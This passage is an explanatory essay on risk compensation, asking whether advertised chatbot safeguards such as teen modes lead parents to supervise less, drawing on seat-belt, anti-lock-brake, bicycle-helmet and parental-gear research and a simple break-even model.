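# Whether advertised AI safeguards make users and parents less vigilant

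## How a safeguard could lower vigilance, and when that matters

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risks or less care when they feel better protected. Researchers have debated it for decades, mostly in relation to cars. For example, a driver who trusts new brakes may brake later and lose some of the safety they added. The same question now arises with AI products for young people. Companies that offer chatbots to families advertise parental controls (settings that let a parent limit, filter or monitor a child's use), special modes for teenagers, content filters and crisis alerts. Parents who see these advertisements may supervise their children less closely, which may reduce safety by more or less than the new features increase it.

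Suppose a father reads over his thirteen-year-old daughter's shoulder whenever she uses a chatbot, then sees an advertisement for a teen mode, switches it on and stops reading. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) offered families "stronger built-in safety protections". That October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* warned that the mode could give parents "false confidence". Whether the daughter ends up safer depends on how many dangerous conversations the mode stops and how many her father no longer catches.

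The teen mode is a safeguard, a product feature meant to prevent harm or warn of it, like a filter, an alert or a child-resistant cap. The advertisement is a safety claim, which is anything a seller tells the public about how well a product or its safeguards protect people. The evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim is called substantiation. Vigilance is the care people take themselves by watching, checking, asking, setting rules and staying ready to step in. Vigilance on behalf of someone else, like the father's, is called supervision.

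### Good and bad reasons to watch less

A father may be right to stop reading his daughter's conversations with an AI if its teen mode really does stop most dangerous ones. His supervision then adds less safety than it used to, and both of them might prefer to spend the time otherwise. Economists treat this as an ordinary trade-off. Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car-safety rules started the modern argument, modelled drivers as people who weigh safety against speed and thrills, and who drive faster when safety devices make speed less dangerous. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of the traffic literature, points out that this model doesn't specify how large the response will be. Drivers who offset only part of the added safety will probably still be safer than before.

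Or the father may be mistaken about how well the safeguard works. The economist Kip Viscusi used the term "lulling effect" when he tried to explain why child-resistant medicine caps had not reduced poisonings. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he blamed parental carelessness, among other things. The term is most useful when it refers only to the part of the change in care that comes from believing a safeguard works better than it does.

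A father who correctly judges how well a safeguard works can look the same as one who overestimates it, since both have stopped checking. A drop in worry doesn't distinguish them either. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) field-tested child-resistant cigarette lighters with 200 people. Users came to think the lighters were safer, but there was no clear sign that they overestimated their safety. To show lulling, a researcher has to measure both how safe people believe the safeguard makes them and how well it actually performs, and then compare the two.

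An advertisement can change only what parents think a filter stops. Accurate advertising would help them relax their vigilance by the right amount, so reassurance is not harmful in itself. Advertising does harm mainly when it leads parents to think the filter stops more than it does. Similarly, in the traffic psychologist Klebelsberg's model, which Vrolix describes, roads get safer when objective safety rises more than the safety people feel, and more dangerous when felt safety rises more than objective safety.

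Painted crosswalks may make pedestrians feel safer while making them hardly any safer. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes a five-year study by Herms that compared 400 marked crosswalks with 400 unmarked ones. Cars hit 177 pedestrians in the marked crosswalks and 31 in the unmarked. More people used the marked ones, but the rate at which they were hit was still about twice as high. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior didn't justify. That is plausible, but the study was not a trial, so some of the gap could come from which crossings were chosen for painting.

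How far a safety claim moves a parent depends on how much the parent trusts it. Viscusi (2024) gives a formula for the way a rational person revises a belief about risk after a warning:

p′ = (γp + ξq) / (γ + ξ)

Here p is the risk the person believed in beforehand, and γ is how firmly they believed it. The message implies a risk q and has informational weight ξ, and p′ is the resulting belief. Viscusi wrote the formula for hazard warnings, which usually raise beliefs about risk, but it also works for messages that lower them. Say the father thought there was a 10% chance that a year of chatbot use would do his daughter serious harm, and an advertisement implies 2%. If he gives the advertisement the same weight as his prior view, he ends at 6%; if he gives it three times the weight, he ends at 4%. If the true figure with the teen mode on is 8%, he is too relaxed in both cases, and more so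 the more he trusts the company. If he thinks the advertisement is worthless (ξ near zero), his estimate stays at about 10%.

Viscusi also reports that when experts disagree about a risk, people tend to believe something closer to the higher estimate, whichever side it comes from. A well-publicized dispute over a teen mode might therefore keep parents watchful, but parents who see only the advertisement won't hear the higher estimate.

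### Break-even efficacy

Suppose that over some period a child would run into N dangerous episodes. Before the safeguard arrives, supervision catches a share s0 of them. The safeguard then stops a share a, which is its efficacy in real use. Supervision, which may have changed, catches a share s1 of whatever gets past the safeguard. The number of episodes that end in harm is:

Before: N(1 − s0)

After: N(1 − a)(1 − s1)

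The safeguard reduces harm only if the lower line is smaller than the upper one, and rearranging gives the condition:

a > (s0 − s1) / (1 − s1)

The right-hand side is the break-even efficacy, the point at which the safeguard's protection exactly makes up for the vigilance it displaces.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 dangerous episodes (N = 100) and that the father's supervision falls from 0.6 to 0.4 once he switches on the teen mode, so he catches 40% of the episodes that reach him instead of 60%. Harm is 40 at first. The teen mode must stop more than a third of the episodes (0.2 divided by 0.6) to reduce harm. If it stops half, 50 remain and he misses 60% of them, so harm falls to 30. If it stops only a fifth, 80 remain and harm rises to 48.

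The offset is the share of the safeguard's protection that is lost to reduced care. With a = 0.5 and no change in supervision, harm would have dropped from 40 to 20. It dropped only to 30, so reduced care offset half of the protection. An offset can be partial, full or more than full.

| Efficacy (a) | Harms if supervision stays at 0.6 | Harms if it falls to 0.4 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 48 | 200% |
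| 1/3 | 27 | 40 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 6% |

Evans uses an equivalent measure for roads. The actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, where f is the feedback from users; an offset of 50% is an f of −0.5. In one study he reviews, stronger acceleration gave drivers waiting at a junction half a second more margin, and they then accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, an offset of about 74%. Evans also allows for positive values of f, where people take more care than before. An example would be a parent who, while setting up a teen mode, has a first real talk with the child about chatbots.

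If a safeguard's efficacy is above s0, it cannot leave a child worse off, at least on the dangers it covers and with use held constant, because even a parent who stops supervising altogether loses only s0. The concern therefore applies when the safeguard is weak or the original supervision was strong. The same drop in supervision also takes a more effective safeguard to offset in a careful household than in a careless one. If supervision falls from 0.9 to 0.8, break-even efficacy is one half. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, break-even is one ninth. For a child whom nobody was watching, it is zero, so even a poor filter is a gain. A company could therefore truthfully report that its teen mode helps children on average while it leaves the children of attentive parents worse off.

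The calculation so far holds the amount of use fixed, but a safeguard may increase it. A father who trusts the teen mode may let his daughter use the chatbot for longer, alone in her room, or a year earlier than he had planned. Writers on road safety described a similar effect long ago. Vrolix mentions an extension of Peltzman's model in which safer cars make parents more willing to let teenagers drive. If use grows by half, and dangerous episodes grow with it, a teen mode that stops 50% of them leaves 45 harms instead of 30. That is more than the 40 without the teen mode, and the efficacy needed to break even rises from one third to about 56%. The model counts only harms, so it leaves out any benefit the daughter gets from the extra hours.

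Reduced care can also spill over to risks that the safeguard does not cover. A parent might watch less closely for bad medical advice because of a filter that blocks only sexual content, or check other apps less because one app has a teen mode. If the example also includes 50 uncovered episodes, and the father's supervision of them also falls from 0.6 to 0.4, harms from them rise from 20 to 30. Those ten extra harms cancel the ten that the teen mode, with an efficacy of 0.5, had prevented among the covered episodes. With N covered and M uncovered episodes, the break-even efficacy is multiplied by (1 + M/N). At these levels of supervision, once there are more than twice as many uncovered episodes as covered ones, even a perfect filter would prevent fewer harms than the reduced supervision adds.

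All of this assumes independence, meaning that the father is as good at catching the episodes the safeguard misses as he would be at catching the others. Often he isn't. Suppose half of the 100 episodes are blatant, such as a request for pornography, and half are veiled, such as a hint of despair in the middle of a homework question. He used to catch all 50 blatant episodes and 10 of the veiled ones. The filter now stops only the 50 blatant ones. Its efficacy is 0.5, but if he goes on reading exactly as before, he still misses 40 episodes, so the filter has added nothing. If he eases off at all, his daughter is worse off. Assuming independence can also understate a filter's benefit. For example, a filter that works at two in the morning, when he is asleep, can stop episodes he could never have caught.

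Alerts violate the assumption more thoroughly because they are meant to work by prompting the parent to act. Alerts that arrive reliably raise s1, but if a parent has stopped checking because they expect an alert, s1 can't exceed the share of episodes that trigger one.

### The stronger claim that people hold risk constant

Risk compensation in the ordinary sense does not specify how much of a safeguard's benefit people offset by taking more risk. The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much bolder claim, which he called risk homeostasis, that the offset always tends towards 100%. In his theory, as set out in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. If a new cigarette were half as deadly, for example, smokers would smoke twice as many. In this theory, only measures that make people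 want to take less risk can bring a lasting improvement.

The theory predicts that the father will respond to a teen mode with an efficacy of 0.5 by cutting his supervision to 0.2, which puts harm back at 40. If the efficacy is 0.9, there would be only ten harms even if he stopped supervising entirely, so to return to 40 he would also have to let his daughter use the chatbot four times as much. Parents might allow some extra use, but it is hard to see why harm should return to the old figure each time. Evans quotes the road researcher Smeed, who made this objection in 1949. Smeed thought drivers would tend to offset safety improvements, but saw no reason why this should always bring back exactly the same number of accidents. Vrolix adds that later critics complained that the theory does not explain in detail how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. The case against overstated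 safety claims does not depend on the theory, because even a partial offset matters where the safeguard is weak.

Wilde's thermostat analogy does help explain lulling, though. A thermometer that always reads too high leaves the house too cold, and the ILO Encyclopaedia acknowledges that actual risk can stay permanently off target if people consistently misjudge it. Experience normally corrects them. Sweden's accident rate fell sharply in 1967, when traffic moved to the right-hand side of the road and drivers were nervous, but it returned to its old level within about a year as drivers found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. A father who has stopped reading his daughter's chats has much less experience to learn from, and he finds out that the filter is poor only if something bad enough happens for him to hear of it.

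### When people compensate

People do not change their behavior in response to every safety measure. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund proposed four conditions for such a change, as Vrolix describes them. People must notice the measure, and it must change how the task feels or how safe they feel. They must have a motive to behave differently. They must also be free to do so, which tight rules or close control can prevent. Hedlund expects no compensation if any of these conditions is missing.

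A parent with an advertised teen mode seems to meet all the conditions for becoming less vigilant. The parent knows about the safeguard because it is advertised. It offers reassurance, which for many parents is its main benefit. The motive to relax is strong, because reading a teenager's chats is tedious and starts arguments. No authority checks whether parents supervise chatbot use, so they are free to stop. If a company instead changes how it trains its model and never announces it, parents cannot relax because of a change they don't know about, so whatever protection it gives should remain mostly intact. Evans makes the same observation about the beams that strengthen car doors, which most drivers have never heard of. On this reasoning, publicizing a safeguard is what gives parents a reason to stop watching, but it is also how they learn that there is a control to switch on.

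Hedlund's conditions are rules of thumb, and one experiment seems to conflict with the condition that people must notice the safeguard. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and presented the helmet purely as a mount. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although the tasks held no danger that a helmet could reduce. If the result is right, protective gear can make people less cautious without their consciously weighing the risk, even in activities where it offers no protection. However, the experiment tested adults wearing headgear in a laboratory, a very different situation from a parent deciding whether to check a phone.

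### What would count as evidence

Studies of risk compensation measure very different things, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as equally strong evidence. The weakest evidence is people's reports that a product feels safer or that they worry less. As the lighter test showed, these beliefs may be correct, and they may not change what people do.

Some studies measure stated intentions by describing a situation and asking people how they would act with and without the safeguard. Morrongiello, Lasenby and Walpole did this with children and found that they intended to take more risks in safety gear in every situation. *Risk-compensation behavior in children*, however, found no link between protective equipment and either signs of risk-taking or the severity of injury. It was based on interviews with 394 injured children, 235 of whom had been using such equipment. Neither study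 settles whether gear makes children take more risks. Asking about the same situation with and without gear encourages different answers, and a sample of injured children leaves out those whose gear prevented an injury.

Observed behaviour is better because it shows what people do when nobody has suggested the idea to them. In the model, it measures the fall from s0 to s1. It does not show whether that fall exceeded the protection, though people often write as if it did. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, make this complaint about research on PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. They say that many studies looked for reduced condom use among people taking PrEP and called any change risk compensation, when they should have tested whether the medicine had become less effective at preventing HIV. They found no evidence that it had. They write as advocates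 of PrEP, but their logical point does not depend on that. They also list earlier measures that met the same suspicion, including the contraceptive pill, needle exchanges and the HPV vaccine. Untested fears of lowered vigilance can keep a good safeguard from people who need it.

Injuries, or whatever other harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, are the strongest evidence because they reflect every factor in the model: efficacy, lost supervision, extra use and, if researchers count widely enough, spillover. But a disappointing injury record doesn't show whether people relaxed or the safeguard never worked. Serious harms are also rare, so detecting a change in them takes large populations and long periods.

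Rojas Castro and colleagues note that isolating the effect of belief would require a trial comparing people who think the measure lowers their risk with people who think it does not, which no one could ethically run with HIV at stake. A chatbot company could run a milder version by giving every family the same teen mode and varying only how the sign-up page describes it. Every description would be accurate, but some would be clearer about what the mode misses. The company would then record how often parents open the controls.

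## Seat belts and bicycle helmets

In 1975, Sam Peltzman evaluated rules for cars from the second half of the 1960s that required American manufacturers to add safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included a seat belt for every occupant, padding on the instrument panel, dual brakes, a windshield that was harder to penetrate and a steering column that absorbed energy in a crash. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

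Peltzman reached this result by relating past death rates to economic and other variables, using the equations to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and comparing the prediction with actual deaths. He also compared states. According to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), extra deaths among people outside cars offset any lives the rules saved inside them. Peltzman argued that drivers have a "demand for risk" and take more risks when a safer car reduces the harm they would suffer in a crash. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published the same year as his paper, is more cautious and describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

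This method depends on an accurate prediction. If the equations predict too few deaths for the years after the rules came in, a safety standard that saved thousands of people will seem to have done nothing. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. It also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and noted that his comparisons across states disagreed with his comparisons over time. Robertson pointed to several other researchers who had found large reductions in occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data. The safety rules now appeared to have cut deaths substantially, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour.

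The evidence is therefore mostly against a full offset. A partial offset is harder to rule out with national totals, because many other things about driving changed in the same years.

### Mandatory belt laws

A better test is to count deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom seat belts affect only through the way drivers behave. If belted drivers become careless, these deaths should rise with belt use. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this in the 50 American states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed during the period. Because the laws took effect in different years, Cohen and Einav could compare states that had just adopted one with states that hadn't yet. They also had figures that earlier researchers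 had usually lacked on how many people wore belts, mostly from observers at intersections.

A simple comparison makes seat belts look harmful, because places and years with more belt use had more deaths per mile driven, including among people inside cars. The likely reason is that people buckle up where the roads are dangerous, and that states promote belts when deaths rise. To correct for this, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, allowing for nationwide trends. They then used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. This second step works if the timing of a law was unrelated to the trend in deaths. They argue that legislative politics mostly set the timing, and they found no significant link when they tested whether earlier trends in deaths predicted a law.

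The table shows the percentage change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by 1%.

| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| The same, using only changes due to the laws | −0.13 | −0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The +0.16 estimate becomes negative when each state is compared with itself. Without that adjustment it looks like risk compensation, and some researchers, including Garbacz, had read similar results that way. Garbacz had nevertheless found almost no compensation when he re-estimated Peltzman's model. Cohen and Einav also found no significant effect of belt use on the number of reported accidents in 17 states.

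Among people in cars, each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising belt use from the national level of 68% to the government's target of 90% would therefore save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government had expected. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the government's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, rather than to careless driving.

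Their result for people outside cars is less precise than "no effect" suggests. The standard error is 0.12, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.28 to +0.20. Roughly 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 inside them died each year. At the top of the range, a 1% rise in belt use would lead to about 10 more deaths a year outside cars and about 47 fewer inside. Compensation of that size would matter, particularly to pedestrians, but it would cancel only about a fifth of the gain. The estimate of 47 already includes any harm that careless drivers do to themselves and their passengers.

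Unlike their other results, one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis showed deaths outside cars rising by about 9% where the law let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt. The rise disappeared in another version, and they left it unexplained. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, later reproduced the original estimates and extended the data to 2019. These stricter laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths in cars and, in the main estimates, no change in deaths outside them. The 9% rise was also no longer statistically significant over the longer period. However, when they gave populous states more weight, moving from a weaker law to a stricter one coincided with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. With this many versions, a few such increases are to be expected by chance, though a small amount of compensation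 would also produce them.

Seat belts protect people so well that drivers are unlikely to cancel the whole benefit by driving less carefully. Cohen and Einav cite a survey of laboratory evidence that belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. To end up no safer, a belted driver would have to raise the risk of a potentially fatal crash by between two thirds and 100%, and few people want to drive that much worse. The benefit of a weak safeguard is easier to cancel. If a chatbot's teen mode stops a fifth of dangerous episodes, a parent who used to miss 40% of episodes cancels the benefit by missing 50% of those that get through. The belt studies are good evidence that people don't always restore the old level of danger, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the safeguard is poor.

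### Brakes and warning systems

Unlike seat belts, which do nothing until there is a crash, anti-lock brakes affect ordinary driving because they let a driver keep steering while braking hard and usually shorten the stop. Drivers can compensate for this added safety by taking more risks, and researchers in Munich found that taxi drivers did. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes their trial, which tested Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. The theory predicts that such brakes will bring no lasting reduction in accidents. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without the brakes, so cautious drivers couldn't pick the safer car. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior and opinions in 1985 and 1986.

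The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety under certain conditions. The overestimate is lulling in the strict sense. Inattention is about the closest parallel in road research to a parent who stops checking, but a driver who relaxes because the brakes really are better may not be making a mistake. The two mechanisms would call for different remedies, because better information would help only with the overestimate.

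Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) describe an early analysis of anti-lock brakes by Kahane in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, a report for the US federal road-safety agency. Kahane found that cars with the brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. The extra crashes could have happened because drivers trusted the brakes and drove faster. To test this, Mazzae and colleagues hid a laser speed gun and a video camera beside several Ohio roads and used number plates to look up which cars had the brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster on average at each site, but the difference was never significant, and the researchers concluded that drivers compensating for the brakes by taking more risks had not caused the extra crashes. By 2000, newer crash data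 no longer showed the increase in cars running off the road.

They measured only speed, so a driver who kept to the same speed but paid less attention would have looked unchanged. Unlike the Munich team, they also didn't compare randomly assigned drivers. But taxi drivers learn what their brakes can do by driving all day, while an ordinary motorist may rarely set them off.

Two other findings in the same report bear more directly on advertising. In an experiment on a closed course, people who heard an explanation of the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised with them drove faster, accelerated harder and began braking later than people with ordinary brakes who heard nothing. The two groups differed in brakes, practice and explanation, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the explanation. In a national telephone survey, many drivers didn't know what anti-lock brakes did, or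 even whether their own car had them. Owners still trusted the brakes more than non-owners did in many of the situations the survey described, and most drivers had learned about their brakes from information they received when buying the car. Hedlund would expect little compensation if many people barely notice a safeguard, but sellers are well placed to make them notice it.

Newer cars have systems that warn drivers when they drift out of a lane, close in on the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched the speeding tickets that Israeli police issued in 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models. Models with one of these systems had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars, distance travelled and type of car. When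 the researchers added parking tickets to the analysis, as a sign of drivers who tend to break rules, the systems were associated with more speeding only in models whose drivers also got parking tickets. The association was stronger in models with more parking tickets.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the data suggests. The police figures are for car models, so nobody can tell whether any individual driver sped up after getting a warning system. Cars with these systems are also likely to be newer and more powerful, and the analysis doesn't adjust for the car's age or engine power. In Ohio, Mazzae and colleagues found that newer cars went faster whatever brakes they had. Still, compensation plausibly differs between people. If parents resemble these drivers, those who weren't watching very closely anyway would relax the most after switching on a teen mode, and their children have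 less supervision to lose.

### Bicycle helmets

Research on bicycle helmets has been more disputed. The best-known study measured how motorists behave around cyclists. Scientific American's *Do Helmets Attract Cars to Cyclists?* describes how Ian Walker, a psychologist at the University of Bath, fitted his bicycle with ultrasonic sensors and rode with and without a helmet while some 2,300 vehicles overtook him. He reported in 2007 that drivers left less room when he wore the helmet. A truck and a bus touched him during the study, both times while he was wearing the helmet, but two incidents are too few to support a conclusion.

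Olivier and Walter reanalysed the same data in 2013, and *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) summarises their objections. With so many vehicles, even a tiny difference counts as statistically significant. Olivier and Walter found no helmet effect when they looked at how often drivers came closer than one metre. The difference appeared mainly among drivers who left more than two metres. A reply, *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking* (2019), maintained that vehicles did pass closer to helmeted riders overall, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. It argued that this might matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum.

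Both positions can be true, since drivers may have passed slightly closer on average without making more of the passes that are most likely to injure someone. The study also had only one rider, Walker himself, who expected a particular result and may therefore have ridden a little differently with the helmet on.

This study is more useful than the others for the question about parents, because the person who takes less care is the driver, not the cyclist wearing the helmet. If Walker is right, drivers relax because somebody else looks protected, much as a father might relax because his daughter's chatbot has a teen mode. But drivers may have relaxed instead because they took the helmet as a sign that the rider was experienced.

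Walker and Tim Gamble later randomly assigned 80 people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap while they played a computer game. Each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned pretend money, but the balloon burst at a random point between the first press and the 128th, wiping out the earnings for that round. Players could stop and bank the money at any time before then. Over 30 rounds, the helmet group averaged 40 presses on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31 for the cap group. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences, at 23 against 19. Both differences are fairly large for a psychology experiment.

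Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmet doesn't seem to have worked by calming people. Whether participants cycled or usually wore a helmet made no difference either. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought the idea of protection to mind and that this made people bolder without their noticing, an effect psychologists call priming. They add that someone would have to replicate the result in real settings before it told us much about safety equipment.

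Radun and Lajunen made the main criticism in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* (2018). The experimenter who placed the headgear on each participant could see whether it was a helmet, and may have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. It is well established that this can happen. In *The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (2018), researchers separately varied the prime participants saw and the prime experimenters believed they had seen. In four experiments, participants' behaviour followed the experimenters' beliefs and not the actual prime. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Bath, where participants did their tasks on a computer, but Gamble and Walker's design can't rule it out.

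Esmaeilikia and colleagues add that thrill-seeking is a stable trait, which a few minutes in a helmet shouldn't change. If they are right, the questionnaire result counts against the experiment, because the helmet group may have had more thrill-seekers by chance, who would have pumped up the balloons further whatever they wore. Gamble and Walker measured anxiety before they handed out the headgear, but they didn't measure thrill-seeking or run the balloon game beforehand, so they can't check whether the groups already differed.

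Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had 35 people cycle 400 metres downhill in Oslo with and without a helmet. Those who usually wore one rode more slowly without it and felt less secure, while the others rode at the same speed either way. A second experiment with 27 cyclists gave a similar result. In 2018 Fyhri and others tested 31 people who did not normally wear helmets, before and after they had spent an hour and a half to two hours getting used to one. In both rounds, their average speeds with and without the helmet on a 2.4-kilometre descent differed by less than one kilometre per hour, which was not significant.

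Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three experiments against risk compensation, although the researchers who ran them thought the first two supported it. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down when you take a helmet off doesn't prove that you sped up when you first started wearing one. That is logically correct, but the Norwegian results would also fit compensation that takes months to develop. Regular wearers would then ride a little faster than they used to and slow down without the helmet, while new wearers would show no change after two hours. The results would fit equally well if regular wearers were nervous people who had always ridden at the same speed and slowed down because they disliked being without their helmets. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same new wearers for a year.

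### Careful people choose helmets

Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and judged that 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three gave mixed results and two supported it. Those two, Walker's passing study and the balloon experiment, came from the same laboratory. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely. Two of the reviewers had a stake in the dispute, since Olivier had co-written the reanalysis of the passing data and Radun the critique of the balloon experiment. But their summaries of the individual studies are detailed enough for readers to make their own count.

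The count is weak evidence because most of the 23 studies could hardly have detected compensation. Eight were surveys and eight used crash records. Only the three Norwegian experiments compared how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. Most of the others compared people who wear helmets with people who don't. Sober, law-abiding people are more likely to wear one, so a difference between the groups may not be caused by the helmet. In Spanish crash records, the odds of wearing a helmet were about 37% lower among cyclists who had committed a traffic violation. In San Francisco, 37% of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, against 55% of those without helmets. German cyclists who crashed without a helmet were more than twice as likely to be drunk as those who crashed wearing one.

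This selection can hide compensation completely. For example, careful cyclists might run 5 of every 100 red lights and careless ones 20, and wearing a helmet might make anyone run 3 more. If only the careful cyclists wear helmets, a researcher will find that people with helmets run 8 and people without run 20, even though helmets have made every wearer more reckless. The ten studies in which wearers behaved better are therefore poor evidence against compensation.

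Selection can also make it look as if people are compensating for risk when they aren't. In Bordeaux, Messiah and colleagues filmed cyclists who had borrowed bicycles. Men in helmets averaged 19.2 kilometres per hour, against 16.8 for men without, which the researchers interpreted as moderate risk compensation. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) object in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that Messiah's team never measured how fast these men rode before they had helmets. Fast riders may be more willing to wear a helmet. Or the same man may ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid sweating, and wear one for a long, fast ride at the weekend. Cyclists wore helmets in only 3.8% of the observations, so the wearers, or their trips, were probably unusual. Of 20 later publications that cited Messiah's study, 15 used it as evidence for risk compensation, and two of the critics admit that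 they had once done so too.

Random assignment removes the problem, as in Munich. A law partly removes it by reaching people who would not have chosen the protection, which is why the belt laws were such a useful test. Esmaeilikia and colleagues describe a similar test for helmets, although they left it out of their 23. When New South Wales made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 and over who wore one rose from 25% to 77% within a year, and observers found that obedience to traffic rules rose slightly. If helmets made people much more reckless, obedience should have fallen. However, there was no comparison group, and the law may have changed who cycled.

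Companies that sell chatbots to families will run into the same problem if they compare households that use their controls with households that don't. Parents who find the settings and switch them on are probably more attentive to begin with. Their children might have fewer bad experiences even if the controls did nothing and the parents had become much less vigilant. A fairer comparison would follow the same families before and after they switch the controls on, or offer the controls to a random half of new accounts.

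### From wearers to parents

The drivers and cyclists in these studies are mostly protecting themselves, which limits what we can infer about parents. A driver feels his seat belt on every trip and still has to watch the road, so his care can fall only so far. A father who has switched on a teen mode can stop supervising his child altogether, with nothing to remind him that he has, and he may not think about the setting again for a year.

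The driver also suffers from his own mistakes. If he follows too closely because he trusts his brakes, he will sooner or later have a fright, and most people slow down after one. A parent may get no such warning, because the daughter has the frightening conversation with the chatbot and may not mention it. She can also respond to the safeguard herself, for instance by trusting the chatbot's advice more because the company calls the mode safe. The studies of belts and helmets involve no second person like her, apart from the pedestrians and the drivers who overtook Walker.

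These differences suggest that parents might compensate more than drivers do, though that is a guess. Many people are more cautious about their children than about themselves, which could make parents compensate less. Studies of how much risk parents allow when a child is wearing protective gear are a closer comparison, because the adult decides and the child gets hurt.

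## Children's protective gear and swimming lessons

Parents say they would let children take more risks if the children had protective gear. DiLillo and Tremblay tested this in 2001 with 151 mothers and their children, who were in grades 3 to 7. They randomly assigned each family to see the same material either with or without safety precautions in use. Mothers then indicated how much risk they would permit, and children indicated how much they would usually take with no adult around. Mothers who saw the precautions said they would permit significantly more risk. The children's answers did not differ significantly between the two versions.

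Each mother saw only one version, so the mothers' answers are more convincing than those from a survey that asks each person about both. The children's result is harder to interpret because, with roughly 75 families in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Mothers who trust the gear most

Morrongiello and Major interviewed mothers by telephone for *Influence of safety gear on parental perceptions of injury risk* (Morrongiello, 2002). According to ChiroFind's summary for the public, *Safety Gear No Substitute for Supervision*, they asked 54 Ontario mothers of children aged 7 to 9 about cycling, swimming, skating, sledding, climbing, running and trampolining. Mothers rated how far they would let their child go in each activity, such as how fast to cycle or how high to climb, with and without safety gear. They allowed more risk with gear in all seven activities.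 They also allowed more risk when the child had more experience of the activity, even without gear.

The mothers who believed most strongly that the gear prevents injuries showed the largest difference. This matters more for advertising than the average result does, because sellers make safety claims to strengthen that belief, and those claims could therefore lead parents to supervise less.

Suppose again that a father catches 60 of the 100 dangerous episodes his daughter would have with a chatbot, so that 40 end in harm. A teen mode actually stops 30% of the episodes, and he can still catch some of the rest. For every ten percentage points of effectiveness he attributes to the mode, his own catch rate drops by four points. If he believes the true figure, he catches 48% of the remaining episodes and about 36 end in harm. If an advertisement persuades him that the same mode stops 70%, he catches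 only 32% of them and about 48 end in harm. His daughter is worse off than she would be without the mode if he believes it stops more than about 43%.

Morrongiello and Major did not change anyone's beliefs, so some mothers may have wanted to give their children more freedom and talked themselves into trusting the gear. The researchers also did not compare mothers' beliefs with how well the gear works, so they could not show lulling in the strict sense. ChiroFind went much further than the evidence when it told parents that greater risks in gear leave children "no safer than if they took normal risks without gear". Asking mothers about speeds and heights cannot establish that the added risk fully offsets the gear's protection.

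### What children do in gear

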